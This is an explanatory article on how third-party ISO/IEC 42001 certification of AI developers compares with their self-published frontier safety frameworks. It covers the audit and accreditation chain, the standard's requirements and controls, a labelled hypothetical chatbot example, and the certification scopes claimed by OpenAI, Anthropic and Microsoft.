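# Third-party audits of AI developers against ISO management-system standards, compared with published safety frameworks

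## Management-system audits and safety frameworks: the background

A company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) can show outsiders two kinds of document about how it handles the risks. One is a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. To get it, the company pays an independent firm to audit how it runs its AI work. The other is a safety framework, which the company writes and publishes itself. It sets out how the company will identify and limit severe risks from its most capable models. A customer, regulator or board member may receive both documents and have to decide how much to rely on each.

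Management-system certification and safety frameworks are awkward to compare because each is strong roughly where the other is weak. Certification involves an outside auditor, but the auditor's criteria have to fit a hospital with one diagnostic tool as well as a laboratory that trains some of the most capable models in the world. A safety framework deals directly with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, but often the only evidence that the company follows it is the company's own account. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an information asymmetry in which the people who implement the framework know how closely the company follows it, but almost everyone else, including senior management, the board and most of the staff, does not.

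In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026). On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

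### Standards for products and standards for management

A management-system standard sets requirements for an organisation's management system, which consists of the policies, roles, procedures and records it uses to set goals and check that it meets them. The auditor reads documents, interviews staff and looks for records showing that people followed the procedures, but does not test the organisation's products. A product standard, by contrast, sets requirements for the product itself. A standard for bicycle helmets, for example, specifies how hard a blow the helmet must absorb, and a laboratory can test this by dropping helmets onto an anvil.

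Three older standards show the pattern. ISO 9001, on quality, requires a company to identify what its customers and the law require and to control its work so that it meets those requirements consistently. A certified factory can still make a mediocre product, provided that the product is what it promised. ISO 14001, on the environment, requires a company to identify how its activities affect the environment and to set and pursue objectives, but contains no emission limits of its own. ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, requires a company to assess the threats to its information and to justify the protections it chooses. Anthropic already held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues.

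All of these standards rest on the assumption that a well-run organisation produces better results on average, and that an outsider who cannot inspect every product can at least inspect the organisation. This approach has some appeal for AI because a developer may replace or retrain a model several times a year. A test of one version can quickly become outdated, while a working management system would cover the next version too. The drawback is that an audit of the organisation looks less closely at the model. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Denmark's national standards body, describes the standard as a way of managing AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The standard uses an old method known as Plan-Do-Check-Act, in which a company plans its controls, puts them into practice, checks the results, corrects what went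 wrong and then starts again.

### Where ISO/IEC 42001 came from and whom it is for

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) write standards through committees that include national standards bodies. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. The standard was published on 18 December 2023 and is 51 pages long (IEC, 2023).

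The scope clause in ISO/IEC (2023) covers any organisation, "regardless of size, type and nature", that provides or uses products or services involving AI. This includes both a retailer that buys a chatbot and the developer of the underlying model. The introduction names features that set AI apart from ordinary software: automatic decisions that nobody can readily explain, behaviour derived from data instead of human-written rules, and systems that continue learning while in use. But it avoids specific guidance on how to run the management processes, and leaves organisations to draw on other standards, accepted frameworks and their own experience. This is sensible for a text that has to serve everyone, and it means that the demands on a frontier developer (one working on the most capable models) depend heavily on what the developer puts into its management system.

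ISO/IEC 42001 shares its clause numbers, core terms and much of its wording with the standards on quality, safety, security and privacy. This overlap can reduce the cost of certification. Tamura (2025), a manager at the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* that a company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can reuse much of its process for assessing risks and auditing itself. The company's additions are mostly specific to AI, above all an assessment of how its systems affect people and society.

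Adopting the standard is voluntary, and ISO/IEC describe adoption as a strategic decision for the organisation. The text has also become a European standard, and SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards body, published its national edition in May 2026. A European standard is not a law, so a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

### Who audits, and who checks the auditor

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relationship to the company being examined. In a first-party audit, a company examines itself, using its own staff or a contractor acting on its behalf. ISO/IEC 42001 requires such internal audits. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when a bank sends its security team to an AI vendor before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, a body that is neither the company nor its customer examines the company. Only this kind leads to a certificate that outsiders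 have reason to rely on.

Independence also has less obvious benefits. According to research that Homewood and colleagues cite, employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they never reported to upper management. People also tend to do better work when they expect an audit. However, the company under examination usually selects and pays the third-party auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. A customer's own team has no such reason to be lenient, but it sees only what the contract entitles it to see and rarely publishes its findings.

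The certification industry addresses the conflict of interest by having a second body check the auditor and a third body check the second. ISO and IEC do not certify anyone. The chain for ISO/IEC 42001 is as follows.

| Who comes under examination | Who examines | Rules for the examination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI developer | A certification body | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| The certification body | An accreditation body, such as ANAB in the United States or UKAS in the United Kingdom | ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 |
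| The accreditation body | Other accreditation bodies, as peers | ISO/IEC 17011 |

The certification body is the firm that audits the developer and issues the certificate, which lasts three years with shorter audits in between. The accreditation body checks whether that firm is competent and impartial. It uses ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets general rules for certifying management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements specific to AI, such as the specialised knowledge an auditor needs. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, about nineteen months after ISO/IEC 42001. Certificates issued during that gap therefore rest on the general rules and any extra requirements the accreditation body set. Bodies that certify products follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, so the distinction between certifying an organisation and certifying a product applies to accreditation as well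 as to the certificates themselves.

At the top, accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and those that pass recognise each other's work. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) used to run these arrangements for certification, and ILAC ran them for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaced both on 1 January 2026, as the IAF announced in *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Mutual recognition is meant to let a buyer in Singapore rely on a certificate from a British firm without commissioning a second audit, which UKAS calls "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Certificates will carry a mixture of marks for some time. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives 1 January 2029 as the expected end date for the old IAF and ILAC marks, or later if regulators or markets need it.

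A firm can sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any accreditation, and to an untrained eye they look much like accredited ones. Anyone presented with a certificate can trace the chain of accreditation by finding the certification body in the register of a recognised accreditation body and confirming that its accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001, not just another field such as information security. Even when the chain is complete, accreditation bodies and their peers vouch only for the auditor's competence and impartiality. Only the certification body judges the AI developer, and it uses a standard written for organisations of all kinds.

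### How safety frameworks began and how many there are

Safety frameworks developed outside this system. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, appeared that September. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, such frameworks describe how a developer plans to "evaluate, monitor, and control" its most advanced models. Most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks and on models that act autonomously. Most also rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards.

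The idea spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish a framework; four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. The number was still twelve in December 2025, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. The other eight signatories had not delivered the framework for severe risks that they had promised. Six had published nothing of the kind, according to METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks in a framework, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

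Publishing a framework has since become a legal requirement for the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. Anthropic endorsed the law and valued the flexibility it gives developers in implementing their safety measures. New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies gain the power to check their claims.

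A company can rewrite its own framework, though. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, and five of them date from February 2026 or later. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, is still in its first edition. Frequent revision may be useful in a field that changes this fast, but anyone checking whether a company kept to its framework must first establish which version applied at the time.

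### Compliance, adequacy and the safety of the model

People often confuse three questions: whether a company does what it says, whether what it says is good enough, and whether its model is safe. They may then take a good answer to one as an answer to all three. The questions require different evidence and, for the most part, different experts.

To check compliance, an examiner uses records, interviews and system logs to establish whether a company does what it says, much as a financial auditor would. A certification audit is mostly a compliance check. The auditor compares the company's practice with the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and with the policies the company adopted to meet them. A compliance review compares the company's practice with its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues, who worked out how such reviews could run, prefer the word "review" because "audit" tends to imply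 a more formal process and a higher level of assurance. ISO/IEC 42006 does not govern these reviews, so a reader cannot judge the reviewer by checking whether it is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

Compliance records cannot establish whether a company's safety framework is adequate. Somebody has to judge whether following it to the letter would keep risk acceptably low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) addresses part of this question by scoring twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. One can object that criteria from mature industries are harsh for a young one, and some companies have since revised their frameworks. The scores still show why compliance alone offers little assurance, since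 a company could pass a compliance review perfectly with a framework that scored only 18%.

A company can follow a good framework faithfully and still release an unsafe model. If its tests miss a dangerous ability, the model will go out with the wrong safeguards even if staff follow every procedure. A careless company can also release a harmless model because the model is too weak to do much damage. Judging a model's safety therefore requires examining the model and the safeguards around it. METR have piloted risk assessments of frontier AI with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which is different from checking whether a management review took place on schedule.

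The White House accord shows how easily the three questions can be confused. According to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, the companies are to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds like a job for people who test models. The companies will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord, which sounds more like checking records. Homewood and colleagues list both accountancy firms and model-evaluation firms as possible reviewers of a safety framework, and suggest pairing them for a more ambitious review. A company that hires only one of the two by 31 December will have its external auditor, but outsiders won't be able to tell from the appointment alone which of the three questions that auditor has been asked to answer.

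## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a company

To be certified, a company must satisfy clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 and choose a set of controls (measures meant to reduce a risk). Annex A lists controls to choose from. India's national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces the ISO/IEC text without deviations. As in other ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks advice. Most of the technical detail about AI is advice.

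### Clauses 4 to 10

Clause 4, on context, requires the company to identify the internal and external issues that affect its AI management system. Suggested examples include the law, contracts and competitors, and the company must decide whether climate change is relevant. It must also determine its role towards its AI systems, because a firm that trains a model will need different controls from one that only uses it. It then identifies its interested parties, which ISO/IEC define to include anyone who believes that a decision affects them, and chooses which of their requirements the management system will address. The clause requires two records, a written scope and documentation of the management system. A written list of issues or interested parties is optional, but a company without one would struggle to show an auditor that it had done the work.

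Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Top management must also provide resources and give someone the authority to keep the management system in line with the standard and report on its performance. The policy is the main record for this clause. "Top management" means whoever runs the part of the organisation within the scope, so if the scope covers one product division, the head of that division may count.

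Clause 6, on planning, contains most of the requirements specific to AI. The company sets criteria for acceptable risk, designs a process for assessing risks and a separate one for assessing how its systems affect people, and decides how to treat the risks. It also sets objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". This work produces a description of the risk assessment process, a risk treatment plan, a list of chosen controls called the Statement of Applicability, the results of the impact assessment, and written objectives. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risk.

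Clause 7, on support, requires the company to provide money and people, make sure that staff whose work affects AI performance are competent, and tell them about the AI policy and the consequences of ignoring it. The company must keep evidence of competence, such as qualifications or training records. It must also control its documents so that staff can find the current version and nobody can alter it unnoticed.

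Clause 8, on operation, requires the company to carry out what it planned under clause 6. It must assess risks at planned intervals or when significant changes "are proposed or occur", put the treatment plan into effect and verify that it works, repeat the impact assessments, and control relevant products and services from suppliers. The standard does not define "significant", so the company has to define which changes qualify. The company must also keep the results of every risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment, whereas the documents produced under clause 6 mostly describe processes.

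Clause 9, on performance evaluation, requires three kinds of check and records of each. In monitoring, the company decides what to measure, how and when. In an internal audit, people chosen for their objectivity examine whether the management system meets the standard and the company's own rules, and whether staff have put the system into practice. In a management review, top management considers the audit results, the monitoring data and the trend in nonconformities (failures to meet a requirement), then decides what to change. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by a manager at the audit firm Schellman, lists completed internal audits, with their nonconformities addressed, among the signs that a company is ready for an external audit.

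Clause 10 covers improvement. The company must correct any nonconformity it finds, deal with the consequences, look for the cause, check whether the same thing has happened elsewhere, and later review whether the fix worked. It must also record what went wrong, what it did and the results.

When TVS SCS UK, a supply-chain company, prepared to manage an AI assistant for its staff, it reused existing processes in the way Tamura describes. According to *TVS Sidekick* (2025), the company first mapped the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 to its management systems for information security, quality, health and safety, and other areas. It then chose metrics for monitoring the assistant, as a starting point for other measures of performance and safety.

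### Risk assessment and impact assessment

The two assessments in clause 6 overlap, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. They start from different places.

In a risk assessment, the company first identifies risks that could help or hinder its AI objectives. It then estimates how serious the consequences would be for the company, individuals and societies and, where possible, how likely they are. It sets a level for each risk, compares that level with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first. If its only AI objectives were faster replies and lower costs, it could overlook a danger to users when identifying risks.

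Clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment, in which the company examines what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. The assessment takes into account where the system will operate and under which laws. The company must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment, so a harm that nobody linked to a business objective can still enter the risk register. The clause sets no threshold for an acceptable result. The company decides in the risk assessment whether a risk is acceptable.

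techUK, a British technology trade association, describes impact assessments as identifying foreseeable impacts and risk assessments as setting strategies for mitigation. This is a useful shorthand, although in ISO/IEC 42001 the choice of mitigation belongs to risk treatment, a step that comes after both assessments.

Guidance on impact assessments appeared about seventeen months after ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42005, covers how to describe a system, its data and models, where it will operate, the people it affects, its benefits and harms, and how it could fail or be misused. It includes a sample template and an annex on use with ISO/IEC 42001. Because it is guidance, a company can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without following it.

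The guidance is stricter than the standard about timing. The final draft of ISO/IEC 42005 advises companies to consider a new assessment when the intended use, users, data, system performance or applicable law changes, among other things, and to finish both the risk and impact assessments before making the change. Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an impact assessment when the company proposes a significant change. But it calls for a risk assessment when significant changes are "proposed or occur", so a company could make the change first and assess the risk afterwards.

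Sources differ on whether every system needs an impact assessment. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the standard with American guidance and European law, describes the assessment as necessary for systems with a high potential impact. Clause 6.1.4 contains no such limit. But under the advice in Annex B, each company specifies the circumstances that call for an assessment, and under the draft of ISO/IEC 42005, a company may assess only "high-risk" systems if it defines "high-risk" in writing. In practice, a company therefore has considerable say over which of its systems get a full assessment.

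### The 38 controls and the Statement of Applicability

Annex A contains 38 controls in nine areas, by a count of the table in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition. Sigman and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* also report 38 controls, but they report nine control objectives. The table has ten objectives because the life-cycle area has two.

| Area | Number of controls | What they cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
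| Policies (A.2) | 3 | An AI policy, its fit with other policies, regular review |
| Internal organisation (A.3) | 2 | Roles and responsibilities, a process for reporting concerns |
| Resources (A.4) | 5 | Records of data, tools, computing power and staff skills |
| Impacts (A.5) | 4 | The impact assessment process, its records, effects on individuals and on society |
| Life cycle (A.6) | 9 | Development objectives and processes, specification, design, testing, deployment, monitoring, technical documents, event logs |
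| Data (A.7) | 5 | Management, acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data |
| Information for interested parties (A.8) | 4 | Information for users, a way for outsiders to report harm, incident notices, reporting duties |
| Use of AI (A.9) | 3 | Processes and objectives for responsible use, keeping to the intended use |
| Third parties and customers (A.10) | 3 | Division of responsibilities, suppliers, customers' needs |

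A company does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It first decides how to treat its risks and which controls it needs, then checks them against Annex A for omissions. It can also add controls of its own design. In the Statement of Applicability, the company lists the necessary controls and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. It can justify excluding a control on the ground that its risk assessment shows no need for it, or that no law or other external requirement demands it.

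Many exclusions are reasonable. A hospital that buys a finished diagnostic tool and never trains a model has little use for a control on managing development data, but a model developer would struggle to justify excluding it.

Excluding some Annex A controls would achieve very little, because clauses 4 to 10 apply to every company. A company that drops the control on having an AI policy still needs a policy under clause 5, and one that drops the controls on impact assessment still has to assess impacts under clause 6. But the main clauses do not separately require event logs, records of where data came from, a channel for staff to report concerns or a way for outsiders to report harm. A company with a plausible enough argument could leave out any of these, and they are among the controls that an outsider would most want a developer of powerful models to have.

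The detailed advice in Annex B is even less binding. A company must consider it but need not record or justify a decision to set it aside. For example, the control on reporting concerns requires only that the company "define and put in place a process". Annex B adds that the process should offer confidentiality or anonymity, protect people from reprisals and have qualified staff with the power to investigate. A company could set up a process with none of these features and still list the control as applied.

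A company must make the necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The company decides what is appropriate, so a customer who wants to read the Statement of Applicability may have to ask for it and may not receive it.

### Requirements for a process and requirements for a result

Of the 38 controls, 25 require the company to document something. Most of the others require it to define a process, assign a responsibility or provide information. The controls govern how the company works and don't set a level of performance that the AI system must reach.

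A few provisions come closer to fixing a result. The data a company uses must meet the company's data quality requirements. A system must meet "appropriate requirements" before deployment, and the company must ensure that people use it as intended. But in each case the company writes the requirement or defines the intended use. The standard does fix some minimum activities, such as keeping event logs while a system is in use, and monitoring, repairing, updating and supporting it. It contains no maximum error rate, no test that a model has to pass and no dangerous ability that rules out release. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a method for scoring AI risks, notes that the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no measure for scoring a system's risk. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which covers AI that controls physical equipment, adds that the standard assigns no technical security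 levels to a system's components.

A comparison by NIST, the US standards agency, illustrates the difference. NIST matched each outcome in its own voluntary AI Risk Management Framework with the corresponding parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One of NIST's outcomes is that a company has demonstrated its system to be safe, with no more remaining risk than it tolerates. The matching entries from ISO/IEC 42001 concern event logs, monitoring, testing and risk assessment. A company could carry out all four and find that its system is unsafe. (NIST's version also depends on the company's own tolerance for risk, so it is not a fixed safety level either.)

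The duty to check whether controls work partly fills this gap. The definition of a control includes a warning that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". Under clause 8, the company must therefore monitor the controls' effectiveness and revise any treatment that fails, so a company that documents an ineffective filter and never tests it does not conform.

### A chatbot update from risk entry to corrective action

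Suppose a company runs a public chatbot and plans an update that will let it answer health questions in more detail. The current version mostly tells people to see a doctor. The figures in this example are invented.

Under clause 4, the company has recorded that it develops and provides the chatbot, that the management system covers the chatbot, and that users, their families, doctors and health regulators are interested parties. Under clause 5, the chief executive has given the head of product safety authority to accept or refuse risks of this kind.

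Under its criteria, the company considers a risk of serious injury unacceptable if more than 1 in 1,000 health conversations contain a dangerous answer. Staff add to the risk register the risk that the chatbot gives a wrong dose, or tells someone with signs of a heart attack to rest, and the person comes to harm. To estimate the likelihood, they put 5,000 health questions to the new version and have doctors grade the answers. The doctors' qualifications are on file, as clause 7 requires. The doctors find 20 dangerous answers, or 4 in 1,000. This is four times the limit, so the company has to treat the risk.

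Meanwhile, other staff carry out the impact assessment. They note that the update could help people who cannot reach a doctor at night, that some users will ask the chatbot for help when they should call an ambulance, and that parents will ask about doses for children. The test contained hardly any questions about children, so the company replaces some of the questions to cover them. It might not have thought to do this from the error rate alone.

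To treat the risk, the company takes four controls from Annex A: testing against release criteria, event logs, a notice to users about the chatbot's limits, and a button for reporting harmful answers. It adds one of its own, a filter that detects emergency symptoms and tells the user to call for help. The company lists all five in the Statement of Applicability, with reasons. In a second test, the doctors find 4 dangerous answers in 5,000, or 0.8 in 1,000. The head of product safety accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the company releases the update.

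The second test is weaker evidence than it looks because, with only four failures, the true failure rate could plausibly be about twice the limit. Clause 6 requires a risk assessment process designed to give "consistent, valid and comparable results", so an auditor could fairly question the size of the test, but the standard sets no minimum size.

After release, doctors grade a random sample of 2,000 logged health conversations each week. They find one dangerous answer in the first week, two in the second and nine in the third. The third week's rate is 4.5 in 1,000, well over the limit. The monitoring record goes to the head of product safety, who switches health questions back to the old version the same day and has staff contact the affected users they can identify.

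An internal auditor from another department then compares the release log with the risk register. In the third week, engineers had rewritten the chatbot's instructions to shorten its answers, and the shorter answers had lost their warnings. The engineers had classed the change as minor, so nobody repeated the risk assessment or the test. The auditor records a nonconformity with clause 8, because a change that affects medical advice is significant and requires a new assessment. The weekly samples had shown that the answers were getting worse, but only the audit established that staff had bypassed the procedure.

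Under clause 10, the company looks for the cause and finds that its procedure never defined "significant change". It checks earlier releases and finds two more that went out without the assessment. It then changes the release software so that any alteration to the model, its instructions or the emergency filter triggers the 5,000-question test automatically. Three months later, the auditor confirms that all eleven changes made since the fix went through the test. The company keeps a record of the finding, the cause, the fix and the result of the auditor's check. At the next management review, top management reviews the case and pays for a larger weekly sample.

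### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Much of this example depended on a number the company chose itself. Clause 6 requires criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" but does not supply them. Annex B advises that the AI policy should reflect, among other things, how much risk the company is willing to take. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, the definition of unacceptable risk has to come from context, contracts or, in the EU, law.

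There is a good case for letting each organisation set its own risk criteria. A hospital with a diagnostic tool has to weigh missed tumours against false alarms, and it knows roughly who its patients are. A model developer has to consider what millions of strangers might do with a general-purpose system. A single limit could hardly suit both, and one loose enough for everybody would be worthless. The hospital also knows its patients better than a standards committee does, and it can change its criteria when the evidence changes, without waiting years for a new edition of the standard.

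The objection is that a lenient company can conform as easily as a strict one. If the chatbot company had set its limit at 5 dangerous answers in 1,000, the update would have passed its first test at 4 in 1,000, and the company could have released it without the emergency filter. The bad third week, at 4.5 in 1,000, would also have been within the limit. With a million health conversations a month, that limit would allow up to 5,000 dangerous answers. The internal auditor might still have objected to the missing risk assessment, but the company's criteria would have given nobody a reason to make the answers safer.

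ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to identify its legal obligations and commit to meeting the requirements that apply to it. The company must also consider the results of its impact assessments, and designated managers must accept the remaining risk, which makes it harder for them to claim later that nobody made the decision. These duties prevent carelessness more than leniency, since a manager can consider an alarming assessment and still accept the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that established risk management standards typically base criteria for accepting risk on explicit methods for determining what risk is tolerable, whereas frontier developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company use either approach, or a weaker one of its own.

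The objection therefore holds wherever the law sets no limit. To judge how strict a certified company is, a customer has to see its risk criteria, but clauses 4 to 10 don't require the company to show them to any outsider except its auditors.

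## Setting the scope and choosing the auditor

Before an audit begins, a company decides which part of its work the AI management system covers and picks a certification body. These two decisions determine much of what the auditor will find. Outsiders can check both on the certificate, which names the certification body and includes a scope statement listing the products, activities, sites and roles covered.

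### Drawing the boundary

Clause 4 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company set the boundary of its management system, as long as it takes account of the issues and interested parties it has identified. The most visible choice is which products to include. A developer might include the chatbot it sells to businesses and leave out the free version, even though both run on the same model. The developer also chooses which sites to include, and for a software company this mostly determines which staff the auditor will interview. If the head office is in scope and a research laboratory in another city is not, the auditor has no reason to visit the laboratory.

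An AI system's life cycle runs from collecting data and training a model through testing, release and operation to retirement. A company can include all of these stages in the scope or only the later ones. It must also identify its role. In ISO's terms, an AI producer designs, develops and tests AI systems, an AI provider supplies AI products or services to others, and an AI user uses them. A frontier developer is usually all three, because its own engineers also use its models to write code and run experiments.

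Suppose a company's certificate covers "provision of the assistant to business customers from the London office", but the company trains its models in another city. The auditor would examine how the London team handles updates, complaints and incidents. The auditor could also ask what the team knew about the model before offering it to customers, as with a supplier's product. The audit would not cover how colleagues elsewhere trained the model.

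A company can have good reasons for a narrow scope. The first audit costs less, the company can start with the product its customers ask about, and it can widen the scope later. A narrow scope may leave out nothing important at a retailer with one chatbot, but it can leave out a great deal at a frontier developer, where somebody could steal a model before its release and staff may use a powerful model internally for months before any customer sees it.

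Leaving an activity out of the scope also attracts less scrutiny than leaving out a control. The company must justify every excluded control in its Statement of Applicability, but that document doesn't cover activities outside the scope. The main safeguard is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, which requires the certificate to state the activities, products and services covered at each site without being misleading or ambiguous.

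### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have had certified

Microsoft describes its scopes most precisely. Bell (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*, announced a certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which are AI assistants for office work. Microsoft has also announced certification for Security Copilot and for Azure AI Foundry Models, a service that gives customers access to models, including OpenAI's. Mastermind issued the certification in both cases, under accreditation from the International Accreditation Service (IAS). (The Azure announcement calls Mastermind "ISO-accredited", but ISO accredits nobody.)

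The Azure certification covers OpenAI's models as Microsoft offers them. Since OpenAI trained those models, an audit of Microsoft can show how Microsoft chooses, adapts and monitors them, but little about their training. The same limit applies to Microsoft's customers. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, a customer seeking its own certificate can use Microsoft's, but must hire an assessor to examine its own controls and Copilot setup.

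Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on 13 January 2025. Schellman issued it under accreditation from ANAB, the American accreditation body. The announcement (Anthropic, 2025) refers to "our AI management system" and to policies for designing, developing and deploying AI, but lists no products or sites. An Anthropic support article includes ISO/IEC 42001 among the company's credentials, but it covers commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API, and sends readers elsewhere for the consumer versions. The company's entry in the Cloud Security Alliance's industry register, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), has no scope statement. These sources don't establish whether the certificate covers the consumer products. The scope statement on the certificate would, and Anthropic makes the certificate available through its Trust Center.

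OpenAI describes the widest scope and gives the least information about who checked it. On its *Security & privacy* page, the company says that it "maintains" an ISO/IEC 42001 management system covering its consumer and business products and models, in its role as AI producer and AI provider. It claims certification through a badge on the page reading "ISO 42001 Certified", but the wording of the text is weaker than in the entry just above, where OpenAI says that it maintains "certifications" for information security and privacy. A company can maintain a management system without having it certified. OpenAI does not name the certification body or the accreditation body on the page.

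OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which of its business products fall under SOC 2 (an accountants' report on security controls), ISO/IEC 27701 and ISO/IEC 27001, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. The overview in OpenAI's *Trust Portal* also omits ISO/IEC 42001. It lists four ISO certifications, all for security or privacy.

These omissions are weak evidence that OpenAI has no certificate. OpenAI introduces the product matrix as a record of security and privacy controls, which would not include an AI management system. The security page is undated, so OpenAI may also have obtained the certificate after July. Microsoft's pages disagree similarly, since its overview lists only the two Copilot products for office work and omits the Azure services. A reader can conclude only that OpenAI says it holds a certificate with a broad scope. Before relying on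 this claim, a customer should ask OpenAI for the certificate, which must name the body that issued it.

The table compares the scopes as the companies describe them in these announcements and web pages. The certificates may contain more detail.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | Consumer and business products and models | No list in the announcement | 365 Copilot, Copilot Chat, Security Copilot, Azure AI Foundry Models |
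| Training | Implied by the producer role | Development mentioned, training not | Development of 365 Copilot mentioned; OpenAI trains its own models |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Not mentioned; no user role | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Research | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Certification body | Not named | Schellman | Mastermind |
| Accreditation body | Not named | ANAB | IAS |

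Of the three companies, only OpenAI specifies its roles. It describes itself as a producer, and producers train models, so training is presumably within the scope. But it does not describe itself as an AI user, which is its researchers' role when they use an unreleased model on the company's own code. An auditor might still examine such use as part of development. None of the three companies mentions it, so a customer who cares about it should ask each of them in writing.

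### What certification bodies must do

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to define the competence needed for each job in the process, from planning an audit to deciding on the certificate, and to show that the people doing each job have that competence. The person who makes the final decision must not have carried out the audit. The standard also treats the client's fee as a potential threat to impartiality and requires the certification body to identify such threats and eliminate or reduce them.

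The strictest of these rules is the ban on consulting. A certification body may not help a client design, implement or maintain its management system, because it would be auditing its own work. It may explain what a requirement means or why it raised a nonconformity, but it may not write the missing procedure. It also may not carry out internal audits for a client it certifies. An auditor who has consulted for a client must stay off that client's audits for at least two years.

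This ban does not stop a firm that audits a company's AI management from also auditing its information security and privacy and writing its SOC 2 report. The overlap between ISO standards suggests that combining audits saves the client time, but combining them also means that a dissatisfied client could take several contracts elsewhere.

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) builds on these rules for AI. It sets generic and specific technical competence requirements for auditors, and has sections on conflicts of interest, outsourcing and the use of external experts. A binding annex covers audit length, and another annex provides a certificate template. The standard has several pages on competence but less than one on conflicts of interest, so most of the protection against a lenient auditor still comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1.

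The competence rules address gaps in auditors' expertise. An auditor with ten years' experience in information security will know how to check access rights and training records, but may not know whether 5,000 test questions are enough to support a claim about a model's error rate. The certificates for Anthropic and Microsoft 365 Copilot predate ISO/IEC 42006, so a customer can reasonably ask whether later audits of the same companies followed the new rules.

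### What accreditation adds and how to verify it

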